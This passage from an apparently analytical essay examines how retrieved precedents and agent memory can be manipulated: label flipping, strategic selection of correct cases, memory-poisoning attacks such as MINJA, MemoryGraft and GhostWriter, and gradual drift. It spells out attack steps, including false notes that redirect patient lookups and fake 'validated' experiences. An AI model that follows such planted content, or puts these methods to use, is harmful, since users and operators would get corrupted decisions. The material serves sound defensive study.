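Much older models showed the same dependence on similarity. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, studied few-shot prompting, in which a model receives some labelled examples before the item it must classify. Wrong labels made little difference when the examples were chosen at random, but hurt performance substantially when the examples were chosen for their closeness to the item. The researchers then had models classify product reviews as positive or negative, and included an example identical to the review being classified. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave that example's label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong. The larger GPT-NeoX did so 94.2% and 81.7% of the time. Lyu and colleagues called this the copying effect.

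Agents show a similar pattern when they reuse whole solutions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tracked three agents that answered questions about medical records, planned driving routes and identified network attacks. The more closely a retrieved task matched the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is only a correlation, and similar tasks often deserve similar answers. But it also holds when the stored output is wrong, so a close match can pass on an error as easily as a good solution.

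### When a search picks the precedents

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which cases the model saw. A real system uses a search, which might return cases that are less similar or whose labels disagree. Yao and colleagues therefore put all 780 near-copies into a store with their correct labels and let a BM25 keyword search pick the top three for each request. They then flipped every label in the store. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 percentage points towards the flipped labels.

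Labelling all three retrieved cases APPROVE instead of all three DENY made a difference of 71.0 points. Flipping the labels in the store has a smaller effect, partly because the correct labels of the retrieved cases are often mixed. For example, flipping turns two approvals and one denial into one approval and two denials, a smaller change than from three denials to three approvals.

Labels may have an extra effect when they are unanimous. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples with the same label, followed by an item that belonged in the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model. When one of the eight labels differed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 42%. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so the figures do not transfer to a current refund agent. They do suggest that one correct dissenting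 precedent could affect a decision more than its share of the retrieved examples would predict.

The 780-case store made close matches easy to find, since it held twelve near-copies of every request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three retrieved cases were copies of that request. When Yao and colleagues removed a request's own copies from the store, flipping the labels still moved DeepSeek's decisions by 15.6 points. That figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary desk, where the closest past case may be only roughly similar. An adversary can push the effect towards the higher figure from the full store by submitting requests that closely resemble the one they want to influence.

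Flipped labels did not detectably move Opus or Sol. But even when every label was correct, Opus agreed with the annotators 19.7 points less often with retrieved precedents than without them, and Sol 15.4 points less often. Flipping the labels brought Opus 12 points back towards the annotators' answers but took DeepSeek 23.9 points further away. Chen and Zhang, by contrast, reported gains from precedents, but the precedents here were invented and deliberately placed on either side of a hard case.

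### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

When a model handles many items in one conversation, earlier verdicts can also influence it, even though nobody retrieved them. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other items with their answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split, and all were accurate.

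The average shift was about five points, close to the 6.3 points that labels from another request produced in DeepSeek. The model's most frequent answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations tested. Some of those changes would probably also occur between two fresh runs, since the models answered with some randomness.

The shift was larger on uncertain items, averaging 13.5 points where a model's answers had varied most in fresh conversations and 4.1 points where they had never varied. It was no larger after fifty earlier items than after five. In two models, it also made no difference whether five one-sided answers came at the start of a long conversation, at the end or scattered through it. An adversary would thus gain little from just adding more items, although Temkit did not test fewer than five.

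The direction of the shift is much less clear. The paper lists a pull towards the prevailing answer among its main findings, but under the scoring formula Temkit defines, mostly negative histories made "no" less likely on average. In one set of examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time in a fresh conversation and accepted all of them every time after ten mostly negative verdicts. The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, especially on uncertain items, but it does not give an adversary a reliable way to choose the outcome.

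### Where an adversary gains most

Together, these experiments suggest that an adversary gains most when the case is a close call and the retrieved precedents are nearly identical to it. The evidence that similarity matters is strong, because Yao and colleagues varied it directly and the effect of the precedents' labels almost disappeared as similarity fell.

The evidence that close calls are easier to move is less direct, since their study has no clear-cut requests for comparison. When they ran the 65 requests another 34 times without precedents, only 24 stayed between 25% and 75% approval. The label effect was 35.1 points on those 24 and 41.5 on the rest, so the most evenly balanced requests were not the easiest to move. The claim depends more on Temkit's findings about uncertain items, and on the fact that labels can't raise the approval rate of a request the model already approves every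 time.

The refund experiments did not include an attack. The researchers wrote the labels, requests and near-copies themselves, whereas a customer cannot write labels at a desk with an authoritative decider. Every decision was a single answer to a short fact sheet, with no chance to ask the host for more information. The figures therefore measure how much a model's decision changes once it is shown certain precedents, not how hard it would be to get those precedents shown to it. Only three of the 780 flipped labels affect any one decision, so an outsider might not need to flip nearly that many to change one.

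The figures are also specific to the models tested, and past trends are a poor guide to the next model. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels on examples in tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while large ones followed the flipped examples. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's largest models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. In the 2026 refund tests, by contrast, the small Claude and GPT models follow wrong labels and the largest do not.

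Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. In the 2023 tests, the examples were the model's main source of information about the task, so following them was arguably correct, whereas the refund models also had written criteria. Training also matters, since Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models followed flipped labels less after training on instructions. On these figures, a desk that moves from Haiku to Opus would lose a label effect of about 30 points, but its facts contrast would remain and could be larger than before. It could confirm this only by repeating the label swap on its own policy and cases, which costs little enough to run routinely whenever the model changes.

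## Choosing which true cases get decided

If a supervisor decides every precedent, an outsider can still influence which cases the supervisor decides, even though they cannot add a wrong label to the store. Lawyers have long used this kind of selection to shape the law.

### Test cases and settlements

Strategic litigation means bringing a lawsuit to shape later decisions as well as to settle the dispute at hand. In the best-known example, lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, spent some twenty years undermining *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 US Supreme Court ruling that allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Their work led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling in which the Court rejected segregation in public schools.

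According to the American Federation of Teachers' article *NAACP v. Jim Crow*, Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's chief attorney in 1933, added graduate and professional schools to its targets. There were few of these schools, and many states had none for Black students, so nobody had to argue about whether two schools were equal. Integrating them also alarmed white voters less than integrating primary schools would. Donald Murray made a good plaintiff because he was plainly qualified for the University of Maryland's law school and its rejection letter gave his race as the reason, so the court had no other ground for its decision. Houston also recognised that winning better funding for a Black school might make segregation easier to defend.

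Thurgood Marshall, Houston's successor, then won several Supreme Court cases about graduate and law schools, but none of them overruled *Plessy*. The *Brown* opinion cited four of these earlier cases as precedent, according to Smithsonian magazine's *To Dismantle the Concept of Separate but Equal* (2026).

Businesses can also influence which cases get decided, without announcing a campaign. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car accident, from "repeat players", such as the insurance company. A one-shotter wants the money, but a repeat player can give up money in one case to get a better rule for later ones. It therefore settles cases that might set a bad precedent for it and fights those likely to set a good one. Because a settlement usually leaves no precedent, the existing precedents tend to favor the repeat player,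 even if judges decide every case correctly.

Galanter's example comes from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a fair-dealing law. The manufacturers could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and go to court when they didn't. It could make sense for them to spend \$40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for \$10,000.

Galanter adds that this works even if an institution does not admit to making rules, as long as one outcome influences the next in a way the repeat player can predict. A refund desk with a case store meets that condition. A landlord with many flats could privately refund guests with strong complaints, so that only weak complaints reach the desk and the store fills with correct refusals. As the refund experiments showed, correct refusals of similar claims can make a model stricter with the next claim.

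Two later studies describe how case law becomes lopsided. Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, analysed court opinions on the US law that grants family and medical leave. She calls the problem "losing by winning" because workers who get what they want often drop out of the case law. Gertner (2012), in *Losers' Rules*, drew on seventeen years as a federal judge hearing discrimination claims. Judges are encouraged to write detailed reasons when they end a case in the employer's favour before trial, and to write nothing when they let it continue. Later judges therefore read one explanation after another of why workers lose. A desk that documents its refusals more fully than its approvals would create the same imbalance without anyone intending it. An agent that stores only some of its experiences could do so too.

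Some economists expect selection to improve the law. In an example from *AI and the law* (2024), the current rule makes Quincy pay for accidents that Genevieve could prevent more cheaply. Quincy has more to gain from challenging this rule than Genevieve would have from challenging the opposite one, so bad rules attract more lawsuits and good ones tend to last. This requires the people a rule hurts to have enough at stake, and enough money, to contest it. A guest who books one holiday a year has little reason to fight for a better precedent. Galanter doesn't claim that the parties' strategy is the main influence on the law, and notes that only a small share of lawsuits involve disagreement about the rules.

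### A court that learns from precedent

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically what selecting cases can achieve. The model has a high court, a lower court and a litigator. Each case is a point $x$ whose position represents its facts. The high court decides cases by a rule $f^*$. The lower court uses a learning method $\mathcal{A}$ to derive a rule $f$ from the high court's past decisions, $S_h$, and $f$ agrees with every precedent.

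The litigator would like the lower court to follow a different rule, $g$, but can only choose extra cases, $S_l$, for the high court to decide. The high court labels them by $f^*$, so every label is correct by its own standard. The litigator's problem is

$$\min_{S_l}\ \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)\neq g(x)\big],\qquad f=\mathcal{A}(S_h\cup S_l)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ describes the future cases that the litigator cares about. Clean-label poisoning also relies on correct labels, but it usually targets one future decision, whereas the litigator wants to change the whole rule.

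At a refund desk, the supervisor acts as the high court and the software that handles routine requests acts as the lower court. In the simplest version of the model, the lower court is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the decision of the closest precedent.

### One correct approval moves the boundary

Suppose complaints about hot water lie on a line from 0, no hot water, to 1, a shower that works perfectly. Under the supervisor's rule, complaints at 0.5 or below get refunds. The software has stored an approval at 0.3 and a denial at 0.7, so it switches from approving to refusing halfway between them, at 0.5, which happens to match the supervisor's rule exactly.

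A guest now submits a true complaint at 0.5, and the supervisor correctly approves it. The highest approved case is now at 0.5 and the lowest denied case is at 0.7, so the boundary moves to 0.6. The software then wrongly approves every request between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a tenth of all requests if they are spread evenly along the line.

| Added to the store | Boundary | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
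| Nothing | 0.50 | None |
| Approval at 0.5 | 0.60 | Approves 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Approval at 0.5, denial at 0.65 | 0.575 | Approves 0.50 to 0.575 |
| Approval at 0.5, denial at 0.52 | 0.51 | Approves 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Denial at 0.52 only | 0.41 | Refuses 0.41 to 0.50 |

Nothing is wrong with any of the records. In the second row, real guests described their showers accurately, and the supervisor decided all three complaints by the rule. The decisions are also consistent, because every approval lies below every denial. A switch anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 would fit the precedents, and the nearest-neighbour method puts the switch in the middle of that gap.

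A counter-case, a correct decision just on the other side of the true boundary, corrects most of the error. A denial at 0.52 brings the software's boundary back to 0.51, while an equally correct denial at 0.65 helps much less. With an approval at 0.5 and the closest denial at $d$, the software's boundary is too high by $(d-0.5)/2$. This error is never quite zero, because a correct denial has to lie above 0.5. It is also the largest error in this direction that anyone can cause by adding correct cases, so a store that already holds denials close to the true boundary is hard to make more lenient.

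The last row of the table shows that without the approval at 0.5, the same denial lowers the boundary to 0.41, and guests with valid claims lose their refunds. A reviewer looking only at the complaint at 0.52 could not tell whether it would make the software's decisions more or less accurate. The desk needs precedents close to the boundary on both sides.

Deleting the approval at 0.5 would also restore the original boundary, but only because 0.3 and 0.7 happen to be equally far from 0.5. It would discard a correct decision about a borderline case, the kind of precedent the desk most needs.

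Unlike a court, which must wait for a real dispute, a refund desk's supervisor can invent a request just beyond the boundary, decide it, and store it with a note that it is invented. Real complaints have no coordinate, so the supervisor would have to take the approved case and change a fact until the claim fails under the policy. Yao and colleagues wrote their near-copies in much this way, so the task is feasible.

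Counter-cases probably wouldn't work as neatly with a language model, since even correctly labelled near-copies on both sides made Opus and Sol agree with the annotators less often.

### Losing on purpose and planning ahead

The litigator's best choice of cases is often not the obvious one. Dutz and colleagues make four observations about this, using a nearest-neighbour court that approves everything while its store is empty. The numbers below are illustrations.

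A litigator can benefit from losing a case. Suppose a landlords' association wants the software to approve requests below 0.05 and refuse the rest, while the supervisor would do the opposite. With an empty store, the software approves everything, which suits the association in only 5% of cases. The association arranges for a request at 0.02 to reach the supervisor, who refuses it. Since the only precedent is now a refusal, the software refuses everything, which suits the association in 95% of cases. The association benefits because the software extends the refusal to requests of 0.05 and above, which the supervisor would have approved.

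Real litigants can also benefit from losing, though usually in a different way. Depoorter's *The Upside of Losing* describes losses that draw attention to the people a law hurts and so provoke a public backlash against it.

Choosing whichever case helps most right now can backfire. Suppose the supervisor approves requests up to 0.3 and the litigator wants the software to approve them up to 0.4. With no cases stored, the software decides 60% of requests wrongly from the litigator's point of view. Any refused case would make the software refuse everything and cut the error rate to 40%, so an impatient litigator might bring one at 0.42. But because the supervisor approves nothing above 0.3, the boundary could then never rise above 0.36. A patient litigator would instead bring an approval at 0.3 and a denial at 0.5, which would put the boundary at exactly 0.4.

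Planning two cases ahead is not always enough either. If the litigator and the supervisor both want approvals in the outer thirds of the line and refusals in the middle third, no pair of cases improves on approving everything. Three cases, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, produce the desired rule exactly.

Sometimes adding any single case makes the software's decisions worse, even when adding several would correct them. Suppose the store holds a denial at 0 and an approval at 1, and both the litigator and the supervisor want approvals between 0.2 and 0.3 and above 0.5. The software is wrong only between 0.2 and 0.3. Adding any one case between 0 and 1 increases the error, but adding denials at 0.15 and 0.35 and approvals at 0.25 and 0.65 together removes it.

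This makes manipulation harder to recognise from individual results. An investigator looking at who gained from each decision might clear the association that lost its case at 0.02. But a long plan is fragile, because another customer's case can come up partway through.

Finding the best plan takes little computation. Suppose the litigator has a pool of possible cases, sorted from left to right. Let $T[j]$ be the lowest achievable error when case $j$ is the rightmost one chosen. Then

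$$T[j]=\min\Big\{E(j),\ \min_{i<j}\big(T[i]-R(i)+R(i,j)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $E(j)$ is the error when case $j$ is the only one added. $R(i)$ is the part of the error to the right of case $i$ when $i$ is the rightmost choice, and $R(i,j)$ is the same part once the litigator also adds case $j$. The method works because a new case to the right of $i$ cannot change any decision to the left of $i$, so the litigator can reuse the earlier result. At the end, they compare the smallest entry with the error from bringing no case. With 30 possible cases, the litigator checks 435 pairs instead of about a billion combinations. Dutz and colleagues also give a version that limits how many cases the litigator brings.

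### When two cases are enough

Real decisions depend on more than one fact, so the other version of the model gives each case $d$ measured features. The lower court is a support vector machine, which separates approvals from denials with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the closest case on each side. Only those closest cases, called support vectors, determine the boundary. The high court's rule and the litigator's goal are also straight boundaries. Under each, cases get stronger in one direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions.

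Theorem 4, which is Theorem 8 in the version that Dutz and colleagues published for the FORC 2026 conference, gives the limits of selection. If the litigator can bring any case they like, they can make the lower court adopt exactly $g$ if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- The angle $\theta$ is more than 0 and less than 90 degrees, no past case lies where $f^*$ and $g$ disagree, and no past case lies exactly on the boundary of $g$.
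- The angle is 0, and no past case lies closer to the boundary of $g$ than $\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the larger of the distances from $g$ to the region that $f^*$ approves and to the region that it denies, which amounts to the gap between the two parallel boundaries.

Whenever $g$ is achievable, two cases are enough. The litigator brings one case that the high court will approve and one that it will deny, on opposite sides of $g$ and equally far from it, along a line perpendicular to $g$. If these two are closer together than any other approval and denial, they become the only support vectors, and the lower court draws its boundary midway between them. When $g$ crosses the high court's rule at an angle, the litigator places the pair next to the crossing, where the high court will approve one and deny the other. The litigator cannot achieve angles of 90 degrees or more, because a boundary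 learned from the high court's own labels always points within 90 degrees of the high court's rule.

Suppose the supervisor considers only how serious the fault was, but the store also records how good the guest's photographs were. A litigator submits two borderline complaints. One is about a fault just serious enough to be approved and has excellent photographs, and the other is about a fault slightly too minor and has poor ones. The supervisor correctly approves the first and refuses the second. Because the two cases differ much more in their photographs than in their seriousness, the software learns a rule that depends mostly on photographs. It may then refuse a guest who reports a serious fault but has no photographs.

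The conditions on past cases protect a desk with a varied record. One old approval of a serious fault with poor photographs could be a case on which the two rules disagree, and that could prevent the litigator from achieving that exact goal. They would then have to settle for the closest rule the record allows.

Choosing from a limited pool is also harder here than on a line. At most $d+1$ cases are needed to fix the boundary, so the litigator can try every set of up to that size. With 100 possible cases and two features, there are about 167,000 such sets. With the hundreds of numbers in a typical text embedding, there are far too many sets to try, although the litigator might still find a good one that isn't the best.

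### What the litigator has to know

The model's assumptions make the litigator powerful. The litigator knows the high court's rule and the lower court's learning method, the high court never departs from its rule, and nobody else brings cases in the meantime. Dutz and colleagues call the model highly stylised and suggest relaxing these assumptions, for example by adding rival litigators or letting the high court explain its decisions.

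An outsider could try to learn the rule a refund desk's supervisor uses by submitting requests. On the line from 0 to 1, ten requests, each halving the remaining uncertainty, would locate the boundary between approvals and denials to within a thousandth. But if the desk stores every decision, the search leaves an approval and a denial very close to the true boundary. These keep the software accurate, which spoils the attack the outsider was preparing.

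They can avoid this by working out the rule from the written policy, or by withdrawing a request before the supervisor decides it, much as Galanter's repeat players settle cases. A desk could watch for customers who often withdraw. Rough knowledge of the rule may also be enough, since in the earlier example a correct approval at 0.45 already moves the boundary to 0.575.

In practice, it is hard to choose cases freely. A guest cannot make a shower fail to exactly the right degree without staging the fault, so an honest complaint has to describe something that really happened. An organisation that hears from thousands of guests has many more real complaints to choose from.

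It is less clear that a language model behaves like the lower court. *When Context Misleads* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. In the Qwen3 base models, worked examples in the prompt were the main source of misleading rules, and larger models were no better at resisting them. But in the refund experiments, Opus and Sol did not follow the labels. Correctly approved near-copies lowered DeepSeek's approval rate, whereas a nearest-neighbour court would have copied the approvals.

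The model therefore applies best to software that must follow past decisions, as in Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding*. Even there, each decision comes from a vote of up to 15 precedents, so one new case changes the result only when the vote is already close. The theorems show that manipulation is possible even when every label is correct, but they do not predict how much a particular desk will face.

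Precedents can also stay on record after the rule behind them changes. In an extension of the model, the high court's rule has changed and some past decisions no longer match it. The court discards old decisions only when no permitted rule could fit both the record and a new decision, and then it discards as few as possible. For a nearest-neighbour court, this happens only when exactly the same case comes back and gets the opposite result. A desk that changes its refund policy should review the old cases itself instead of waiting for that to happen.

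If the boundaries are straight and the conditions of Theorem 4 hold, a litigator can force out the outdated decisions and install $g$ with at most $2d+1$ cases, or five when there are two features. The proof uses cases with extremely large feature values, which real customers could rarely supply.

### Open advocacy and hidden steering

Choosing cases to change the law can be legitimate. In 1956, Virginia extended its ban on soliciting legal business to cover the NAACP's work. In *N. A. A. C. P. v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects such work as a form of political expression. The organisation had operated openly for years, published its aims, and refused to fund suits that sought only "separate but equal" schools. Its clients could withdraw at any time, and the school authorities they sued had both the opportunity and strong reason to answer in court.

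American courts treat lawsuits that nobody really contests very differently. In *Lord v. Veazie* (1850), two men had made a contract purely so that one could sue the other over it. They wanted a ruling on river navigation rights that a third man, Moor, also claimed. They agreed on the facts, and Moor learned of the case only after they had submitted it to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court declared the judgment void and the scheme a contempt of court. It did not object to friendly lawsuits in which the parties truly disagree but admit known facts to save money.

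A court can reject such a case even if none of the evidence is false. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant had sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent control allowed, and the trial court held the law unconstitutional. It turned out that the tenant had sued at the landlord's request, under a false name, and had never met his own lawyer. The government did not argue that the tenant and landlord had given the court false facts. The Supreme Court threw out the judgment anyway, because the case lacked an "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights".

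A customer who quietly steers a refund desk falls between these cases. The desk often hears only the guest, and the people the precedent will later affect get no notice, much like Moor. But a guest with a cold shower has a real dispute with a desk that is free to refuse, so the claim is not a sham. Secrecy alone doesn't make the steering improper either. Repeat players rarely announce why they settle, and this is lawful, although Albiston argues that the legitimacy of the resulting case law is open to question.

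The better objection to hidden steering is that it takes away other people's chance to respond. In the hot-water example, one correct denial at 0.52 undoes nine-tenths of the shift. A landlord who knew that the approval at 0.5 had become a precedent could get that denial by contesting the next slightly weaker claim. If the desk keeps its precedents private, the landlord can't know that the case is needed, and only the desk can provide it.

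## Records a system writes from its own use

When a system writes its own precedents, a request that the model allows once can become a precedent for the next one, whether or not the policy supported it. If a supervisor decides every precedent instead, an outsider who wants a more lenient record has to find a case that the supervisor will approve.

### How an interaction becomes a record

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an agent that saves each request with its own reasoning and actions if the task counts as a success. An outsider, such as a customer asking for a refund, can't edit this memory but can still influence what it stores through ordinary use, because the customer writes the request and the request shapes the agent's reasoning.

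Agents differ in what makes them save something. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four "write channels":

- **Explicit instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's permanent instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When a conversation ends or grows too long, the model summarises it and saves the summary.
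- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent turns what it did into a reusable set of steps.

Only the first channel needs text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model selects what to store, so a plain statement can enter memory just because it seems useful.

Dash and colleagues also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each test planted one item in something the agent was handling, such as a file, an email or a web page. The researchers then checked whether the item had reached the agent's memory. If it had, they asked a related question in a new session to see whether the agent followed the planted item.

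| Planted item | OpenClaw: stored (%) | OpenClaw: followed, if stored (%) | Hermes: stored (%) | Hermes: followed, if stored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| Invented past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Average of all attack types | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. For attacks that use an invented past success (a false precedent), that share is about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on Hermes.

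Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Hermes saves more readily, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters and loads what it has saved into every new session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. They conclude that agents which write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to poison, and that the same behavior makes agents better at long tasks. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two agents on one model can't show which of these differences matters most.

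The attacks with no suspicious wording were also harder to detect. The best of four existing detectors, PromptArmor, caught 84.44% of the attacks with recognisable signals and 42.50% of those without.

The attackers in MPBench could not talk to the agent and did not share its memory with other users. A customer seeking a refund has both advantages, since the desk answers anyone who writes in and can use one customer's case as a precedent for another's.

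### Poisoning a memory with questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can attack an LLM agent's memory using only questions. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory.

In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a false note saying that the data has moved to the second patient's file. The agent follows the note, looks up the wrong file and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then asks again with a shorter note. The agent can now retrieve its earlier answer, and it repeats the redirection with less prompting. Eventually the saved question looks like one any clinician might ask, but the saved reasoning still leads to the wrong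 patient. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that record and follow its reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested agents that searched medical records, shopped online and answered multiple-choice questions. All three ran on GPT-4, and the shopping and multiple-choice agents were also tested on GPT-4o. In the medical and shopping tests, they mixed 15 attack questions in random order with 50 from ordinary users. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of later questions about the target. The rate for later questions ranged from 57.0% on one medical dataset to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

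The shopping agent stored only tasks that the user judged successful. The attack still worked because the attacker, as the user, judged their own tasks. A refund desk that saves a decision whenever the customer seems satisfied would have the same weakness.

MINJA's first questions are not strictly benign on their own, because someone with access to the patient files could see that the note is false. A screen that looked for this trick caught 131 of 135 attack questions on one medical dataset, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 123 on the same medical dataset, but also flagged 34 of 50 honest questions. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), by contrast, every task and stored experience is harmless on its own, and the harm comes from combining them.

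### False success stories in documentation

An outsider who can't question the agent may still be able to give it something to read. Srivastava and He tested this on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. They wrote a documentation file containing code that built a memory of 110 past "experiences" when the agent ran it. A hundred of these described sensible work, while the other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and recording it as passed, and had labels like "validated" and "safe".

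The agent then received 12 ordinary requests and retrieved 48 records for them. Of these, 23 (47.9%) came from the ten bad records, which made up 9.1% of the memory. The bad records were retrieved so often partly because their descriptions resembled common requests. The agent also combined keyword and embedding search results, so a record needed to rank highly in only one of the two searches.

This is weaker evidence than MINJA's. Srivastava and He say that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only what it retrieved. They also wrote all the records and all 12 requests themselves. The attack requires an agent that runs code it finds in other people's documents, and such an agent would give an attacker more direct ways to do damage.

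*When Agents Remember Too Much* criticises MINJA because the attacker needs to be able to talk to the agent, and MemoryGraft because its test didn't use a state-of-the-art agent. The first objection is reasonable for a private assistant but not for a refund desk, where customers routinely talk to the agent. The paper's own attack, GhostWriter, arrives in emails that an assistant reads as part of its job. In one example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. Across five agents, about 98% of the planted messages reached memory and about 60% later took effect.

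### What honest records do to an attack

The system retrieves only a few records as examples, so legitimate records can keep planted ones from being retrieved. This was unlikely in MINJA's main tests because none of the ordinary users' questions mentioned the patient or product under attack.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack with and without honest records already in memory. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. When it started with six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67%. It rose again to 38% when they used four attack questions and let the agent retrieve ten records (the whole memory by then) instead of three. The test covered only one pair of patients, so the exact figures mean little, but the fall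 is very large for six records.

Dong and colleagues had found something similar in one of their settings. As they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, MINJA's success on one medical dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and barely changed on the shopping task. They suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and alike, so genuine records about other patients crowd out the planted ones.

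*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) reported much lower success for MINJA. Gowda put ten planted entries in a memory with 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, preferences and calendar events, and retrieved the top five for each question. The top five included a planted entry for only 14% of the targeted questions, and GPT-4o-mini never acted on one.

The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 76.8% and zero is not a failed replication. Dong and colleagues attacked agents that copy worked solutions, while most of Gowda's entries are facts about a user, which leave less to copy. The mix of topics also mattered. When Gowda used a memory with more uniform subject matter, the share of questions that retrieved a planted entry rose from 14% to 58%. Every record in a refund desk's case store is about a refund, so 58% is probably the better guide to retrieval there. Neither figure measures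 how often a refund agent would follow what it retrieved.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *MemoryDojo*. They placed a malicious instruction in one tool result received by an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then had the agent carry on with other tasks. They tested five memory systems, first with no earlier history and then after about 48 sessions of harmless conversation.

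| Memory system | Runs affected, no history (%) | Runs affected, with history (%) | Later tasks affected, no history (%) | Later tasks affected, with history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46.77 | 31.45 | 8.24 | 4.66 |
| Graphiti | 25.00 | 12.90 | 2.73 | 1.54 |
| Letta | 37.90 | 0.00 | 14.29 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 32.26 | 21.77 | 6.43 | 2.58 |
| Memora | 60.48 | 45.16 | 8.44 | 5.32 |

A run counts as affected if the agent carried out the instruction in at least one later task. The history weakened the attack in all five systems but stopped it only in Letta, where the agent had been following the instruction in the largest share of later tasks. The planted text was an explicit instruction, which a screen has a fair chance of catching, so these figures are better evidence of how long bad content lasts in memory than of how easily harmless-looking content gets in.

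Together, the four studies make it likely that honest records protect a store, and that the protection depends on what those records are about. Two records about the right patient gave more protection in one test than 75 extra questions did in another. A refund desk is therefore most exposed where it has few precedents, and an adversary who knows this can submit requests early, for example just after the desk opens, changes its policy or starts to cover a new kind of booking.

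### Drift

Some of the material planted in the attacks so far is false or openly malicious. The records a system writes from its own use can also go wrong through small steps that each look consistent with the last.

In the earlier hot-water example, complaints run from 0 (no hot water) to 1 (a shower that works perfectly), and refunds are due up to 0.50. Suppose the software approves any complaint within 0.05 of one it has already approved, and stores each approval as a precedent. If the highest approved complaint is at 0.50, the software will approve a complaint at 0.55, which then lets it approve one at 0.60. After ten such steps the highest approval is at 1.00, and the desk is refunding guests whose showers work perfectly.

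If $h_0$ is the highest approval at the start and $\delta$ is the tolerance, then after $n$ steps the two designs give

$$h_n=h_0+n\delta\quad\text{(every approval counts)},\qquad h_n\le h_0+\delta\quad\text{(only reviewed cases count)}$$

In the second design, the software may still wrongly approve the complaint at 0.55, but it can't use that approval as a precedent, so the highest approval stays at 0.55 however many complaints arrive. This assumes the reviewer compares each case with the written policy. A reviewer who only checks whether a decision matches the closest precedent would pass all ten.

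This can happen without anyone planning it. If honest complaints are evenly spread along the line, one in twenty falls in the 0.05 just above the highest approval, and each of those raises the limit by 0.025 on average. The limit passes 0.95 after roughly 370 complaints. An adversary mainly speeds this up, passing 0.95 with ten well-chosen complaints.

Removing the first mistake doesn't undo the later ones. If a supervisor deletes the approval at 0.55 after the tenth step, the approvals from 0.60 to 1.00 remain in the store and still support one another. To undo them, the supervisor has to find every decision that relied on the deleted one.

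A language model has no fixed tolerance of 0.05, so the example can't predict how fast a real desk would drift. The store does accumulate weak claims labelled APPROVE. In the refund experiments, precedents of this kind raised DeepSeek's approvals most, but those experiments never fed the model's decisions back into the store. Models that ignored labels, such as Opus and Sol, might not drift this way.

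### Boiling frogs

Security researchers found the same problem in anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when activity departs from it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied one that monitors traffic in a large computer network. Such a detector has to keep relearning because normal traffic changes. An attacker can exploit this by sending extra traffic before an attack, so that the detector learns to treat the attack's pattern as normal.

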